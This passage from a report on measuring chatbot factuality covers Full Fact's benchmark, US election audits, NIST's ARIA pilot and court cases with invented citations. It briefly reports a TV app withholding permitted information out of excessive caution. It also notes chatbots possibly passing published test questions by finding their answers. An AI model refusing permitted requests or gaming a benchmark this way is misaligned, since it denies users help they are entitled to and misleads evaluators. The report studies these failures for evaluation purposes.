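- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that it may not be.
- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and in different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

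Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave an old figure or policy as current, and several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

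The fault with the four nations would be easy to miss in an ordinary benchmark, where the question writer removes any ambiguity by specifying, for example, the rule in Scotland. A real user just asks about the rule, and a good answer has to point out that it depends on where they live. An airline has the same problem with customers who don't mention their ticket type.

Consistency and timeliness can also conflict. If a benefit rises on 1 April, a chatbot that still gives the March amount after that is consistent but wrong. The reference answer has to change on the right day, and graders should count a change in the reply as an inconsistency only if it doesn't reflect a change in the facts.

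Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often people get bad answers, and Full Fact chose them for their public importance, not at random. Publishing the benchmark answers lets outsiders check the grading, but it also makes the answers available to chatbots in later rounds. A model that answers from memory can use them only after its developer trains a new model, while an assistant with search can find them the same day. In Full Fact's earlier trial, Grok and one Gemini model used the charity's own fact check to correct themselves about a fake picture of Earth, while two other Gemini models kept calling it real. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year. If chatbots improve on the 22 published questions but not on new ones, they have probably found the published answers.

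The trial also suggests regrading each reply in full. After Full Fact's article appeared, Grok withdrew an invented quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

### Three audits of election answers

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, three organisations tested how well chatbots answered election questions. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) tested seven chatbots. The US broadcaster NPR reported on it, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) published *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on many news topics, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of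 Midterms* (2026).

| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| IFPG | Anything outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| ISD | Potential to mislead a voter | 12% |
| ISD | Misleading, or accurate but missing important information | 28% |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

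These figures range from 6% to 90%, and much of the spread comes from how the studies defined a fault. IFPG asked about the practicalities of voting, where an official website usually has the answer, while Forum AI also graded bias and sources, on which people disagree more. The 6% and 90% figures count different faults, so they are not comparable as rates of "wrong" answers.

The averages also combine products with very different error rates. In the IFPG study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on voting about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Assuming all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four did so about 7% of the time on average. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, an error that could keep someone from voting. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of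 the findings.

ISD found that GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete information in 89% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 84% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64%. Meta's Muse Spark came last with 61% and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

### Specialist tools and developers' own figures

AI tools that search trusted documents can still hallucinate, though companies often sell such search as a cure. Magesh and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to the three research tools that Karnatak and colleagues mention, which LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The tools' hallucination rates were 17% to 33%, lower than GPT-4's. These rates include answers that cited a source that didn't support them, so some of the answers counted may have stated the law correctly. Some questions had false premises, and the set was probably harder than a lawyer's typical searches.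 A tool can misread what it finds in a professional database, and a chatbot that searches the airline's fare rules could misread those too.

Developers have the best access to real questions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety and performance document released with the model in August 2025, reports a test of models with web browsing on prompts chosen to represent ChatGPT's traffic. A model grader looked for major factual errors and found at least one in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5's reasoning version, 22% from the earlier o3 and 20.6% from GPT-4o. In the EBU and BBC study, which used GPT-4o through free ChatGPT, journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20% of answers. The two tests used very different questions and graders, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is some evidence that the journalists were not unusually strict.

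The main weakness of OpenAI's figures is that nobody outside the company can repeat the test, because the prompts are private. The grader also agreed with people on only 75% of claims. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, so the figures are more useful as an example of what a developer can measure than as a guide to today's ChatGPT.

### Fixed prompts, attackers and ordinary users

NIST (2025) tried to combine several kinds of evidence in the pilot of its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI). Developers submitted applications for three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning trips. In model testing, evaluators sent the applications a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make an application fail, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing,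 people used an application for its intended task, then answered a questionnaire about whether they trusted it and would act on its suggestions.

Seven annotators worked through 508 conversations. NIST then combined their labels with the users' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published examples for one application per task:

| Kind of test | Trip planner | TV series | Meal planner |
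|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each is a different application and task. Within a column, no kind of test always gives the worst result. Compared with people's own conversations, the fixed prompts made the trip planner look much safer and the meal planner much riskier. One of the few meal prompts asked for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", and a handful of prompts like that can dominate a score. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst of the three results. This rule is cautious, but it means an odd list of prompts can determine the overall score.

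The results for the TV application show why NIST wanted both users and annotators. Users' answers gave a score of 0 for spoilers, so they believed they had seen none, but annotators' labels for broken rules in the same kind of session gave 3.26. Someone who hasn't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler, just as a passenger can't recognise a wrong deadline. The annotators may have been recording excessive caution as well as spoilers, because withholding permitted information also broke the rules and users rated the application as mediocre on helpfulness and completeness.

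Even annotators struggled without reference answers. In the uncalibrated labels, they answered "unable to determine" in 111 of the 741 cases where they had to decide whether an application had broken its rules. Field testing of this kind also differs from real use, since NIST gave people the tasks and a bad answer had no real consequences for them, such as a missed flight.

### What reported harm can show

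Some errors are discovered only after someone has acted on them. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases with citations made up by AI, compared with roughly 200 a year earlier. In one of them, two lawyers had to pay more than $110,000 after filing briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded its fee of about AU$440,000 for a government review that contained made-up academic references.

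These cases show that invented sources get past professionals whose job includes checking them. We can't calculate an error rate from them, because nobody knows how many court documents lawyers have written with AI. The 1,598 bad documents would be 1.6% of 100,000 but only 0.016% of ten million. The count also leaves out every false citation that no judge or opponent noticed. Its eightfold rise could be due to more lawyers using AI, courts looking harder, or more careless checking, and it could have happened even if models now invent fewer cases than before. For an evaluator, the cases are better evidence of how much harm an error does, the c in the expression for knowledge risk, than of how often errors occur.

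Complaints have similar limits. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) draws on 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments that mentioned seven chatbots between November 2022 and June 2025. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the complaints by the seven qualities that NIST expects of trustworthy AI, and its labels matched human ones in 87% of a sample of 200. People complained most about validity and reliability, a category that covers both made-up facts and other failures to do the job.

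Users can complain only about errors they notice. If an assistant's mistakes became subtler, complaints could fall while the harm grew. People who post on forums about AI also aren't typical users. Complaints about an airline's assistant are therefore useful mainly for improving its test set, since each one may point to a kind of question the set lacks.

### Why audits and benchmarks disagree

GPT-5.5 got 37% of the questions wrong on AA-Omniscience in spring 2026, yet 89% of its answers in ISD's audit on voting rules were accurate, specific and complete. AA-Omniscience consists of specialist questions and doesn't allow search. Voting rules should be easier for any assistant that voters use, because they are written for the public and appear on official websites. A hard benchmark makes a model like this look much worse than an audit does.

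Assistants can also make more errors in use than on benchmarks. On the revised AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon gets only about 2% of questions wrong at its medium setting, whereas the EBU and BBC found significant inaccuracies in a fifth of news answers. Part of the difference is due to progress, as the models are more than a year apart. A news answer with ten facts also has more chances to go wrong than a benchmark answer with one. News changes faster than the facts in a benchmark, and auditors usually test a product's default version, while a leaderboard tends to feature a company's strongest model.

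Web search changes how often assistants decline to answer as well as what they know. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that chatbots spread false claims in 35% of its tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. The EBU and BBC add that the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero over the same period, as they adopted web search. If all the remaining answers were correct, the share of correct answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard's headline that the failure rate had nearly doubled is true, but counting correct answers would then have shown an improvement. If a correct answer earns one point and declining earns zero, the older chatbots score higher only when a false answer loses more than about 0.8 points. For January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) puts the rate of false claims at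 more than 28% for 11 chatbots, but it tested only ten false claims, so a different selection could easily change this rate.

Most audits also don't compare the assistant with what people would use instead. NPR and NewsGuard did so in August 2026, when they asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. An airline can make a similar comparison by having colleagues ask its telephone staff the audit questions. If the staff misstate 8% of the fare rules and the assistant misstates 5%, the assistant is an improvement.
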